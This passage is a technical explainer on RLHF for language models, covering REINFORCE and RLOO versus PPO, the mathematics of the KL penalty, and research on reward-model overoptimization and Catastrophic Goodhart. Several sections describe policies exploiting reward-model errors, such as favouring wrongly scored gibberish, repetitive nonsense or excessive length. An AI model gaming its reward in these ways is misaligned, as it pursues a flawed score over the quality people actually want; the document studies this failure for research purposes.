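- about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, for which labelers ranked between four and nine responses
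- about 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, with no human labels

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a person can produce a lot of data after reading a prompt once. But these comparisons overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they trained it on all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

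Most of the ranked responses came from the supervised models, and only some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. This mix is close to the offline labelling that had worked badly in Pong.

Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion weights, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with examples of good responses in its prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. They also preferred the largest InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, so reinforcement learning improved the outputs beyond what imitation had achieved.

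Fine-tuning on human feedback also lowered performance on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by mixing in updates that made the original pretraining text more probable, which did not noticeably change the labelers' preferences.

### A whole response as one action

Besides the pretrained start, reinforcement learning for language models differs in other ways too. The result of adding a token to a text is always known in advance, whereas a Walker policy has to learn from experience what happens when it applies a torque. In these experiments, the reward model also scores each text only once, when the text is complete.

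Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, explain that text generation with one final reward therefore reduces to a much simpler problem, a contextual bandit. The whole response counts as one action. A prompt arrives, the policy picks a response, the reward follows, and the episode is over. The probability of this action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

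π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Although the number of possible actions is enormous, training requires only a sample of them and a rule for changing the policy's weights in response to their rewards. The simplest such rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

The goal is to raise the average reward, Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y), where the sum covers all possible responses. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in weight space in which a quantity rises fastest. For any probability, ∇π = π · ∇log π, so

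∇ Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y) = Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

E is the average over responses that the policy samples. (R contains a KL term that depends on the weights, but this dependence contributes zero on average.) In practice, the program samples a response, finds the change in weights that would make that response more likely, and multiplies this change by the reward. A higher positive reward raises the response's probability more, and a negative reward lowers it.

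This works badly if the rewards have an awkward zero point. With scores of 102 and 101, the program would push hard towards both responses, and only over many samples would the better one gain ground. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b:

E[ (R(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

With b = 101.5, the program pushes towards one response and away from the other, each with strength 0.5. The baseline reduces the variance, which is how much the update from a single batch fluctuates around the average update. It leaves that average unchanged because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π(y|x) zero. R − b estimates the advantage, the quantity that COACH assumes a trainer's feedback expresses.

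A simple baseline is the average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The first has a baseline of (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.33, and an advantage of 2.67. The second has a baseline of 1 and an advantage of 0, so it produces no change. The last two each have an advantage of −1.33.

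### What PPO adds, and whether a strong start needs it

PPO treats every token as a separate action and estimates how much each one contributed, using a value network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. The value network is a fourth large network alongside the policy, the reference policy and the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value network's weights separate from the policy's because early updates to a shared network could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining.

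A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much PPO relies on the value network's predictions. At λ = 1, PPO uses the reward the response received, and the prediction serves only as a baseline. At lower values, PPO replaces more of that reward with predictions about later tokens. This reduces variance but introduces bias, because the predictions may be wrong.

PPO also clips its updates. It compares each token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and gives no further credit for changes beyond a set ratio. With a 20% limit, raising a good token's probability from 10% to 12% counts in full, but raising it further adds nothing to the objective. Clipping is meant to prevent a single batch from badly damaging the policy.

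In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that agents with random weights need these safeguards but pretrained language models mostly don't. They point out that earlier researchers who found REINFORCE too noisy for language had started from random or weak policies. A fine-tuned model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In a 7-billion-weight Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most likely token received about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the 16 most likely received more than 90%. The policy's samples therefore vary less than the vocabulary size suggests, which should make the updates less erratic.

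When the safeguards were tested one at a time, reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ dropped to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, so relying more on the value network's predictions made the policy worse. Clipping affected less than 5% of the training signal on average, and the policy learned slightly better without it.

They then compared complete algorithms on Reddit summaries and on HH, a dataset of conversations that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 instead of human judges to compare each model's outputs with the responses in the datasets.

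| Method | Unit of action | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| PPO without clipping, λ = 1 | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, average reward as baseline | Whole response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four samples | Whole response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Treating the whole response as one action worked at least as well as treating each token as a separate action, and it removed the value network. RLOO's advantage comes partly from more sampling, since it needs several responses to every prompt.

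PPO may have been capable of better results than these experiments show. On HH with Llama, its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which probably made it lose some comparisons on helpfulness. PPO was also tried with only two learning rates, compared with three for RLOO. This objection applies less to the tests of λ and clipping because they compare versions of the same algorithm.

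Ahmadian and colleagues also did not run the same algorithms from a weak starting policy, so their results show that a simple optimiser can work on a strong language model but do not prove that the strong start is the reason. The single reward at the end of each response could also explain part of the result, because it gives the value network little to learn from in the middle. Researchers have continued to propose optimisers since then, and Lambert cites two from 2025, DAPO and Group Sequence Policy Optimization, alongside PPO and RLOO.

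### When the steps matter again

Treating a response as one action is no longer accurate when the model has to react to something partway through. In a live conversation, as Clay and colleagues note, the next situation depends on the user's reply. The same applies to an agent that runs a program and reads the output before deciding what to do next. REINFORCE still gives the right direction on average, but other people's choices and unexpected results add noise to the final reward.

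Such tasks can also be very long. Clay and colleagues estimate that a conversation of many turns could easily involve more than 10,000 actions, while famous earlier successes of reinforcement learning involved 250 to 3,000. If the reward comes at the end, it is hard to tell which action caused it, a difficulty that Knox and Stone's Tetris example also raised.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and earns 1 if the program works at the end and 0 if it doesn't. A value network estimates a 50% chance of success at the start. The estimate rises to 70% when the agent finds the faulty file, then falls to 10% when it deletes a function that the program needs. The repair fails. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.5 assigns −0.5 to every action, including finding the right file. The value network can instead assign +0.2 to finding the file, −0.6 to deleting the function and −0.1 to the rest. These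 add up to the same −0.5, but most of the penalty goes to the deletion.

REINFORCE would eventually learn this too, since finding the right file happens more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But it would need more attempts, and each attempt at a long task takes a lot of computation. This is the main argument for keeping a value network. The argument depends on the network's estimates being good, and the network has to learn them from the same scarce successes and failures. An alternative is to reward intermediate steps directly, using a second model to check each stage of the work. Ahmadian and colleagues tested neither long tasks nor intermediate rewards, so their case against the value network applies to single responses with one score at the end.

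## What the KL penalty does

Christiano and colleagues used an entropy bonus for robots, and Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty for GPT-2. The two are the same penalty with different reference policies.

### The objective and its optimum

Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short, KL-regularised fine-tuning maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

This is the average of the reward R that Ziegler and colleagues used, with the reference policy written π₀ instead of ρ. They took the idea from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who in 2017 used what they called KL-control to fine-tune a sequence model with rewards based on music theory.

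The policy that maximizes J has a simple formula. To find it, write both terms as one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Now define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. If we put this into the sum, the terms with π₀ cancel:

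J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence cannot be negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior with π₀ as the prior.

The formula is easiest to use as a comparison between two responses:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

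The change in the odds between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, so responses with equal scores keep their original odds. The coefficient β sets how much each point of reward changes the odds. At β = 1, one extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000.

Ziegler and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit, with reward scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on GPT-2's samples. The optimal policy for these settings is far from GPT-2, and training does not necessarily reach it. In their simulated sentiment task, they estimated the optimal reward by sampling many continuations from GPT-2 and reweighting them. After 2 million training episodes, the policy's reward was still clearly below this estimate, although longer training closed most of the gap.

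The entropy bonus fits the same formula. If the reference policy gives each of N possible responses a probability of 1/N, then

KL(π ‖ uniform) = Σ π(y) · log( N · π(y) ) = log N − H(π)

where H is the entropy. Since log N is a constant, subtracting this divergence has the same effect on training as adding the entropy. For any other reference policy,

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + E[ log π₀(y) ]

The KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a reward for responses that are likely under the reference policy. For a language model, this reward reflects what the model learned in pretraining about which texts are plausible.

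### Three replies

Suppose a model can give only three replies to a prompt. The reward model scores an ordinary reply 0 and a good one 2, but mistakenly scores a gibberish one 5.

| | Ordinary reply | Good reply | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.2999 | 0.0001 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.239 | 0.756 | 0.005 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.849 | 0.114 |
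| Optimum at β = 1, uniform reference | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.946 |

At β = 1, the three reference probabilities become 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.2999 × 7.39 = 2.216 and 0.0001 × 148.4 = 0.0148. Dividing each by their sum, 2.931, gives the third row. The gibberish is now about 50 times as likely as before, but it is still rare because it started at one in ten thousand.

If the reference is uniform, as it effectively is with an entropy bonus, all three replies start with equal probability. The mistaken score then determines which reply the policy favours, and the policy produces gibberish 95% of the time.

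A low β has a similar effect even with the original reference. Gibberish becomes more likely than the good reply when exp(3/β) exceeds 0.2999/0.0001, or 2,999, which happens when β is below 0.375. The penalty therefore keeps a wrongly scored bad reply less likely than a good one only if the scoring mistake divided by β is smaller than the natural logarithm of how many times rarer the bad reply is under the reference.

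The example also makes the entropy bonus look better than it is, because it contains only one piece of gibberish. Nearly all of GPT-2's 10^113 possible 24-token continuations are gibberish. If one in 10^80 were readable, readable text would have to score about 184 points higher than gibberish to receive half the probability at β = 1.

### Keeping the text coherent

Ziegler and colleagues tried both alternatives on the simulated sentiment task, with the review classifier supplying the reward. Without a penalty, the policy responded to three different book excerpts with the same words: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The two published samples for each excerpt were identical.

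They then added an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats, equivalent to about 10^13 equally likely continuations. The samples now differed from one another but were still strings of words such as "instantly", "overwhelmingly" and "Liam". Both policies averaged about +8 on the classifier's scale, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that a review is positive.

An entropy bonus can thus restore some variety to the text without making it coherent English again. The classifier had learned to tell good reviews from bad ones, which did not require it to recognise nonsense. Even a careful human judge might not have provided that signal, since Ziegler and colleagues asked their labelers about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They describe the penalty as part of the task's definition.

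### Preserving variety

The penalty would be useful even if the reward model were perfect. Without it, the objective is the average reward, and the policy that maximizes it produces only the highest-scoring response. Suppose that two equally likely replies are both excellent and score 2.00 and 2.01. The optimal policy without the penalty always gives the second, while the optimal policy at β = 1 gives it only about 1% more often than the first.

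Korbak and colleagues call this narrowing distribution collapse and distinguish it from poor exploration and inaccurate rewards. A policy that had tried every response would still settle on the best one, and more accurate rewards would not prevent the collapse either. Korbak and colleagues list translation, summarization, story writing, dialogue and code generation among the tasks in which researchers have seen outputs become less fluent or less diverse after training on reward alone.

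Korbak and colleagues argue that it helps for a model to keep a spread of possible outputs even when a task needs only one answer, such as the best summary of a document. They say the spread of the model's probabilities is a useful measure of its uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Methods that sample several outputs and compare them can do better, but they need a model that still produces different outputs.

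The penalty can preserve only the variety that the reference policy already has. The optimal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among responses with equal scores, but makes lower-scoring responses rarer relative to higher-scoring ones. A smaller β strengthens this effect.

### Staying where the reward model is accurate

A reward model's scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from the responses in its training data. The three replies show what this can do to the results. Suppose that people would score the gibberish −3, not 5:

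| β | KL from the reference, in nats | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.27 | 1.36 |
| 0.25 | 8.97 | 4.95 | −2.91 |

The predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward rises, levels off and then collapses. Researchers call this overoptimization, and Stiennon and colleagues saw it when they weakened the KL penalty on their summarization models.

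Measuring overoptimization precisely with human judges would take a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model from the InstructGPT project, with 6 billion weights, instead of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

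They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n does not change any weights, but its output still has a KL divergence from the original model, log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this is about 1.8 nats. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas fitted the gold score:

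Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a describes the initial improvement, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 4 nats, the model returns to its starting score at 16. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

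Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion weights improved less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

The same pattern appears in *direct* alignment algorithms, which adjust the policy from comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these algorithms, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

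### How far the policy can usefully move

The square root in these formulas follows from the optimum derived above, if rewards have a normal distribution. Suppose that the reference policy's responses have a standard deviation of σ in reward. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its shape unchanged. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is σ²/(2β²), so

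gain in reward = σ · √(2 · KL)

Moving 2 nats gains two standard deviations, but gaining four takes 8 nats.

This is the gain in the score being optimized. If that score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, a fixed share of the gain is a gain in the true reward, and that share is half when the reward and the noise have equal variances. Gao and colleagues use this argument to show that random noise alone cannot explain the decline in true reward they observed, because the true reward would keep rising, only more slowly. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model might correctly learn that longer answers tend to be better, and then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

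The useful distance also depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond K ≈ log M, moving further cannot be expected to help, because the labels do not contain enough information to say which direction is better. Doubling the number of labels extends the useful distance by only log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

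They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports sharply diminishing returns more strongly than it supports this exact formula. The results were similar when they reweighted samples according to the formula for π*. They did not train a policy or use human judgments.

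### A penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle sooner, at a smaller divergence. Training without a penalty and stopping at that divergence would have given the same gold score.

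At a given KL distance, the penalty raised the reward predicted by the small reward model but did not raise the gold score.

This counts against the idea that the penalty steers a policy towards genuinely better responses, at least in this setup. The distance still matters, since both methods work by limiting it, but neither method determines the right limit. A developer who sets β too low or stops too late gets an overoptimized policy, and has to judge the true quality of the responses separately to find out.

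Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed drift from the starting model, even without an explicit penalty. The researchers could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

### When a few scores are extremely wrong

Limiting how far a policy can move works only if it has to move far to exploit the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how common very large errors are. The paper treats the predicted reward as the sum of true quality and an error. If the error has a heavy tail, the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

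Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains at least about 10 points of predicted reward. Its KL divergence is

0.01 · log( 0.01 / 10⁻⁹ ) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

If the policy instead produces errors above 100,000 one time in ten thousand, the gain is still about 10 points and the divergence falls to 0.002 nats. A policy can gain any amount of predicted reward with almost no divergence by producing ever rarer and more extreme errors, while nearly all its responses remain as good or bad as before. If the errors had an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), both policies would diverge by about 10 nats.

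If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as β approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights, on tens of thousands of sequences, some of random tokens and some written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test with random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points.

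There are several reasons not to expect this kind of failure from current reward models. The tests found no sign of errors that were large enough and that a policy could exploit with a small enough KL penalty. Even if a policy that exploits such errors exists, training may never find it. Capping the reward would also rule out the failure, though a cap can be a mistake when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would no longer try to avoid very large losses.

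The light-tailed results are hard to square with Gao and colleagues' repeated finding that true quality fell, because it should not fall if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make a response worse. They also suggest that a better search might find heavier tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have them. In either case, the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

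### When a program can check the answer

Training on mathematics problems with known answers does not require a reward model, because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one and return 1 or 0. This removes or weakens several reasons for the KL penalty. The checking rule does not become less accurate as the policy changes, and the reward cannot exceed 1. Gibberish rarely ends in the right answer, so the reward also somewhat discourages incoherent text.

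The penalty also has a cost here. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, the formula for π* gives a success rate of

p · exp(1/β) / ( 1 − p + p · exp(1/β) )

With β = 0.2, the policy's success rate rises to 94% on a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, but only to 60% on one that it solves 1% of the time. The penalty therefore limits the policy most on the problems where it has the most to learn. Removing the penalty also avoids running the reference model during training.

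As β approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100% and the KL divergence approaches log(1/p), which is 2.3 nats for p = 0.1 and 4.6 nats for p = 0.01. In the limit, the policy is the reference policy with the wrong answers removed and the right ones kept in their original proportions. The policy can therefore reach a perfect score without moving far from the reference, unless the reference almost never succeeds.

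Without a KL penalty, any policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward. Such a policy could repeat one solution every time or write its working in a form that nobody can read. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning still tends to find a solution close to its starting point, because it learns from the policy's own samples. Each update makes some of the policy's existing responses more likely and others less likely. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers that it would almost never have written.

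With a reward of 0 or 1, training of this kind provably converges to the perfect policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, provided the family of policies is convex. A family is convex if any mixture of two policies in it also belongs to it, which is not generally true of neural networks.

The experiments are more informative about real models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, much like RLOO, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The reward was based only on success or failure, and there was no KL penalty. As the models improved at the new task, their performance on unrelated tests barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached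 similar scores on the new task but reduced performance on the unrelated tests much more, especially when the new task was mathematics.

To find the cause, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Method | Learns from the policy's own samples | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Reinforcing only correct samples | Yes | No | Low |
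| SimPO, a method that compares right and wrong answers | No | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | High |

The difference came from the source of the samples, and wrong answers had little effect. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the lower forgetting to training on the policy's own samples rather than to the KL penalty. In that work, supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced forgetting when the samples were refreshed at every pass through the data, but samples from the initial policy alone were not enough.

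Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. They measured the divergence of the original policy from the new one. The penalty uses the opposite order, which explained nearly as much in the image experiment (93%). Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they chose the training labels to keep the divergence as small as possible. They have not explained how a larger divergence on one task damages performance on others, or tested the largest models.

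A policy that learns only from its own samples can still need the penalty. The policy that wrote "These These These" for Ziegler and colleagues learned this way, as did the policies that Gao and colleagues trained without a penalty, whose gold scores eventually fell. Whether the penalty is needed probably depends on the reward. A checker gives every correct answer the same score, so a policy that is always right has nothing further to gain. A reward model gives almost every response a different score, and there is nearly always a stranger response that scores slightly higher.

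### Relaxing the penalty at critical tokens

The penalty's strength can vary between tokens. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) weakened it at tokens where the pretrained model was uncertain. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 85 million weights from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits while writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add slightly longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

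Most of the model's mistakes came from a few tokens where it had to handle the extra digit. It tended to treat the number as if it were shorter, and one such error always made the answer wrong. The pretrained model was also much less certain at these critical tokens than elsewhere. The ordinary KL penalty discourages changes to the pretrained model's behaviour even at these tokens, where that behaviour is wrong.

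They therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by

( 1 − H / H_max )^k

where H is the entropy of the pretrained model's prediction, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and k is a setting. Suppose there are 16 possible characters and k = 10. If the pretrained model splits its probability equally between two characters, the penalty falls to about 6% of its normal strength. If it gives one character 99.9%, the penalty stays at about 96%. The policy can therefore change its mind about the extra digit while keeping the format of the calculation.

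The weighted penalty worked significantly better than the ordinary one for a model pretrained on up to seven digits and fine-tuned on eight. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often rose and then dropped back to its initial level, whereas with the weighted penalty it rose and stayed high. The advantage held over a wide range of k.

The model was small and the task simple, and Vassoyan and colleagues leave larger models and other subjects to future work. The comparison with the ordinary penalty also doesn't show whether removing the penalty completely would have worked as well. The method depends on the pretrained model being uncertain when it is wrong. If it is confidently wrong, the penalty stays near full strength and the policy has very few correct samples to learn from.

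## Fine-tuning read as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form, since it multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. Korbak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning with a KL penalty is Bayesian inference, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for understanding it.

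### From reward to evidence

They begin with distribution collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs when it is trained on reward alone, and attribute it to the objective. An agent that has to act can take the best action, but a language model is also a generative model, and people expect it to produce a range of texts.

Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward counteracts the collapse, but makes the reward for a text depend on how likely the policy is to write it. Korbak and colleagues accept that this is formally reinforcement learning, but that description gives no reason for choosing this particular reward. They look for a starting point from which the penalty can be derived.

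They find one in an event O, "this text is good", with probability

P(O | y) = exp(r(y))

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the scores have to be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest score from all of them achieves this without changing the optimal policy. Suppose that r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the reference model's texts, given that they are inoffensive:

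P(y | O) = π₀(y) · P(O | y) / P(O)

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability that it is inoffensive | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.540 | 0.150 | 0.001 |
| Posterior probability | 0.781 | 0.217 | 0.001 |

The products add up to 0.691. This is P(O), the chance that a random reply from the reference model is inoffensive, and it is the same quantity as Z.

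The table uses β = 1. Other values raise each likelihood to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, this is equivalent to ten judges independently finding the reply inoffensive, and reply A receives 99.9% of the probability. As β approaches zero, A's posterior probability approaches 100%.

### Training as variational inference

The formula for the posterior can't be used directly to generate text, because Z is a sum over every possible text and a language model needs a probability for each next token. Variational inference handles such problems by searching for the distribution closest to the posterior within a family that is easy to sample from. Here the family is all the distributions the network can represent with different weights.

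Rearranging the two earlier expressions for J(π) shows how this distance relates to the KL penalty:

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

The divergence on the left measures the policy's distance from the posterior, and the one on the right measures its distance from the starting point. Since log Z is fixed, increasing the reward minus β times the penalty always brings the policy closer to the posterior. Training starts with KL(π ‖ π₀) at zero and would ideally end with KL(π ‖ π*) at zero.

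Korbak and colleagues also reach the objective from the other direction, by asking how probable it is that the model's text is good. With β = 1,

log P(O) = log Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y))

= log Σ π(y) · [ exp(r(y)) · π₀(y) / π(y) ]

≥ Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

= E[r(y)] − KL(π ‖ π₀)

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Statisticians call the last line the evidence lower bound. In the example, log P(O) is −0.37 and the bound for the untrained policy is −0.73. The gap of 0.36 nats is the policy's KL divergence from the posterior, and training is meant to reduce it to zero.

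The penalty has a different role in this derivation. Without it, the expression would not measure the distance to a posterior that includes the pretrained model's knowledge.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues divide fine-tuning into modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, and inference, which means producing text from it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. If a chatbot must never curse but may otherwise behave as before, its developers can define

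π*(y) = π₀(y) · b(y) / Z

where b(y) is 1 for texts without curse words and 0 for the rest. The remaining texts keep their original proportions, so this target does not favour repetitive or incoherent text.

The division also separates having the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. When reversed signs led Ziegler and colleagues' policy to write explicit text, training was successfully moving the policy towards the wrong target, so longer training would have made the problem worse. In their simulated sentiment task, the target was as intended, but the policy had not reached it and the reward stayed below the estimated optimum. Changing the reward model would not have fixed that.

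### Sampling without changing the weights

Rejection sampling can produce text from the posterior without any training. For the chatbot that must not curse, the program generates a reply, discards it if it contains a curse word, and tries again. The remaining replies have exactly the distribution π*. With graded scores of zero or less, the program keeps each reply with probability exp(r/β). With the values in the table above, it would keep 69% of replies and need about 1.4 attempts per kept reply.

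The number of attempts rejection sampling needs grows as 1/Z. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020), GPT-2 used the word "amusing" in about 6 of every 100,000 texts. At that rate, rejection sampling would need nearly 17,000 attempts for each text containing the word.

Best-of-n sampling limits the number of attempts in advance, but its output does not follow the posterior exactly. In the earlier example of the penalty, the best of four samples would be an ordinary reply 24.0% of the time, a good one 76.0% and gibberish 0.04%, while the posterior at β = 1 gives 23.9%, 75.6% and 0.5%. Gibberish is more than ten times rarer under best-of-n because picking one of n samples can make a response at most n times as likely as before, however high its score.

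For long texts, the two distributions can become similar. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that best-of-n approaches the optimum for a fixed KL limit if n is the exponential of that limit. A limit of 10 nats would require about 22,000 samples. The proof assumes, as a simplification, that tokens are independent of one another, which is far from how language works. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) covers the case where tokens form a Markov chain, in which each token depends on what came just before.

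### Setting proportions directly

Khalifa and colleagues define the target first and then train a policy to approximate it. They specify the target through constraints, such as that every text must be about sport or that half of all texts must mention a woman. A reward for individual texts cannot express the second constraint directly, because it concerns the whole collection. From all the distributions that satisfy the constraints, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. For a single constraint on a proportion, this has the form

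π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ · φ(y)) / Z

where φ(y) is 1 if the text has the desired feature and 0 if it doesn't.

A GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Reaching 50% means raising the odds from 0.074/0.926 to 1, so λ is ln(0.926/0.074), or about 2.53. A reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, with β = 0.40, would give the same KL-regularised optimum. Khalifa and colleagues choose the proportion and calculate the strength of the reward from it, whereas RLHF developers usually choose β and then observe the result.

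The trained policy wrote about women roughly 36% of the time. With a different set of constraints, the share of biographies about scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20%, although the goal was 40%. Since the target distributions match the desired proportions almost exactly, most of the shortfall comes from inference.

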